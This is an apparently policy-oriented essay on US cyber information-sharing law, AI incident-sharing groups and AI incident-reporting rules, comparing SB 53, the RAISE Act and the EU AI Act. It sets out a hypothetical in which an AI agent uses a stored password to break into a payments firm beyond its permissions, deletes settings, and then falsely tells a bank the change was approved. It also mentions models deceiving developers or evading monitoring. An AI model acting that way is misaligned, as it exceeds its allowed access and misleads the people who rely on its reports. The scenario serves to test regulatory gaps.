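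Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House of Representatives included a ten-year extension of the law in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has no extension. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials want a plain extension. So the obstacle is a dispute about free speech, and hardly anyone involved objects to banks warning one another about attacks.

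The legal briefing *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* treats the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. If that is right, Congress covered the gaps afterwards, but a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether a warning could go out that day could not have relied on the later renewal.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the sharing body for health care, saw almost no effect on sharing among its members in autumn 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. He did see organisations become less willing to share with the federal government. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said much the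 same about existing members but thought the uncertainty might have put off new ones. Both men work for sharing bodies and want the law renewed, so their admission that members kept sharing is fairly credible.

### The government's automated programme

The US government's own sharing programme has a weaker record. In 2016, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, began Automated Indicator Sharing, in which participants' computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

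| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 came after one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, left. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security company, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2 million. The inspectors blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. They also surveyed 135 participants, but only ten replied. Those ten found the service useful, but organisations that had left might have answered differently.

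*Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, is more favourable to the law as a whole. It concludes that the law improved sharing between government and the private sector, partly because outside organisations previously had no readily available way to share. Neither report measures how many attacks the sharing stopped, which is the result that matters. One telephone call may be more useful than a million outdated website addresses, so the amount of information shared is not a good substitute measure.

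### New arrangements for AI companies

The 2015 law does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. In November 2026, GAO said experts were concerned that uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

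The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new centre, the AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security across critical industries, much as FS-ISAC does among banks. A year later, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In November, a US AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

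CISA already has contacts in those industries but is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle without CISA. The idea of a sharing centre transfers easily from banking to AI, but a new group has to build the trust and contact lists that an older one already has.

AI companies also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. This arrangement resembles a very small FS-ISAC. A warning can travel quickly among so few members, but removing the sender's name does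 little to hide who sent it. Hospitals and water companies are not members, so they depend on someone in the Forum deciding to warn them.

### What the reporting laws require

Legislators have made some reports compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports from developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act has one incident-reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The table compares these with three rules written for ordinary computer incidents.

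| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Within | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | Incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's services | The bank's federal regulator | 36 hours | May 2022 |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Major computer incidents at financial firms | The national financial regulator | 24 hours at most for the first notice | January 2025 |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Not yet; the White House is reviewing the final rule |
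| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
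| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Effectively postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU postponement affects only the last row. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reporting duty depends on those rules because a company must know whether its system counts as high-risk. The duty for general-purpose models kept its original date.

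The deadlines are less strict than they look because each starts when someone notices or confirms the incident. A company that takes two months to search its records can still report on time.

The definitions matter even more. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury
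- a catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it close to California's. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, covering death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment.

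### One incident under all the rules

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, a bank in New York and another in Dublin are using the same AI agent, supplied by a large Californian developer, to look after their computers. The agent lacks permission to restart a server, so it finds a stored password, enters the network of a company that processes payments for both banks, and deletes some settings. Card payments stop for five hours. The banks lose $40 million between them, but nobody is hurt. In its summary for the New York bank, the agent falsely states that the payments company had approved the change.

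The older financial rules clearly cover this. The Dublin bank must send its regulator a first notice by Tuesday, and the New York bank has 36 hours after deciding that the incident is serious enough. Either bank could also warn FS-ISAC members within the hour, though neither has to. If a misbehaving agent counts as a cyber threat, the 2015 law would probably protect an American warning sent on Monday, but it would not protect one sent the following Monday unless Congress acted.

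The AI laws largely do not cover this incident. SB 53 probably requires no report, because nobody died or was injured, the losses are far below $1 billion, and the agent deceived a customer rather than its developer. The RAISE Act is not yet in force and probably would not require one either. Under the EU AI Act, the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The developer's lawyers could dispute whether $40 million of losses counts as serious harm to property, and they would have some time to do so. For similar reasons, SB 53 probably would not have required reports of the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal or the false tip to Philadelphia police.

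The financial regulators therefore learn that payments stopped, but their forms cover the outage, so they may never learn of the agent's false statement. A hospital that uses the same agent hears nothing. If the agent had tried the same trick at that hospital a week earlier and failed, none of the AI laws would have required anyone to report the near miss. Those laws also don't require a developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into, because their reports go to officials.

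If the payments failure had stopped an ambulance service from buying fuel and a patient had died, the developer would probably have had to report it within 15 days in California and within 10 under the EU's code. The agent's behaviour would have been the same with or without the death. Since the point of reporting is to learn before someone dies, a better trigger would be the behaviour, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission.

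Existing rules worked faster than the new ones, which supports the claim that past lessons transfer. But the existing rules treated the incident as an ordinary outage and could easily have lost the one fact that other users of the agent needed.

### Incidents that cross borders

The invented incident involves two countries, but neither country's regulator has to tell the other's government. Governments need escalation criteria, which are rules for deciding when a national incident becomes an international one. Chatham House proposed in 2026 that countries agree on such criteria in advance as "red lines". Crossing one would set off a prepared procedure, such as an alert to other governments that someone had used AI to help design a biological weapon. International bodies could run some of these procedures without a new treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing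 crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI.

Red lines are hard to draw. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement about thresholds, or about whether anyone had crossed them, blocked joint action. AI companies' published thresholds for dangerous abilities differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has reached one. Simple criteria based on events would cause fewer arguments, because nobody would need to judge how dangerous the model was. A government could alert others if an incident had caused harm in a second country, if the same system was running there, or if stopping the incident required another country's help. The payments failure would meet the first two criteria on the first day.

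In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Chatham House recommends back-channels of this kind because large international meetings move too slowly for an emergency.

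A channel between rival governments can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could call early to explain that the break-in was unintended. But either government can refuse a call, as China did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked to speak with its defence minister after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Each government would also worry about revealing a weakness, and if a company hid an incident from its own government, that government would have nothing to pass on.

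### How much outsiders should see

Nearly everyone in the debate supports incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor include compulsory reporting of adverse events among the policies worth having however AI develops. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. Its steering committee includes several researchers who fear that AI could escape human control. Defenders of the transfer claim could also cite the document's point that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

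The first disagreement is over what a company must reveal when nothing has visibly gone wrong. People worried about loss of control do not think incident reports are enough, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and a deceptive model might show no signs of a problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore want independent outsiders to have secure access to test models that may behave differently when they know someone is watching. That could mean access to unreleased models and internal records.

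Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules and audits, but by their own criteria, permanent access to a company's internal systems would be precautionary. They would probably want more justification for it than for a report on actual harm. They should still find it easier to accept than a ban, because it would burden the developer and not its customers. Chatham House takes a middle position. It wants companies to share whatever has no implications for national security or competition, though AI companies could withhold a great deal on competition grounds, and it wants governments to be able to demand more in an emergency.

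Wider access can also make people less candid. FS-ISAC members speak freely partly because regulators are not listening, and an engineer who expects every message to reach a prosecutor will write fewer. Since 1976, American aviation has addressed this problem by letting pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly, though not for accidents or crimes. AI companies could have a similar system for near misses, alongside compulsory reports of serious harm.

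### Reports to people who cannot act on them

A warning helps only if the recipient can act on it. FS-ISAC's alerts go to security teams that can block a malicious address within minutes. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. If the office received a report that an agent was breaking into payment companies, it could pass the report on and later include the case in an anonymized annual summary.

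Mengesha and colleagues think that state capacity is the bottleneck. As more companies and governments set thresholds and reporting duties, governments receive more signals that call for action, so they need more staff and clearer powers. In the United States, capacity has declined in some respects. Daniel told Roll Call that companies now receive fewer alerts from CISA, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He attributed both changes to lower federal staffing and spending on cybersecurity.

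More reports could even make matters worse for an overloaded recipient, as volunteers who maintain open-source software found when AI tools began reporting flaws faster than they could fix them. If a new law raises an agency's load from five reports a week to five hundred without adding staff, an urgent report may wait behind hundreds of trivial ones. Before setting a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days for companies, legislators should decide who will read a report that arrives on a Saturday night, how quickly they must respond, and which of the emergency powers they can use or ask a minister to use.
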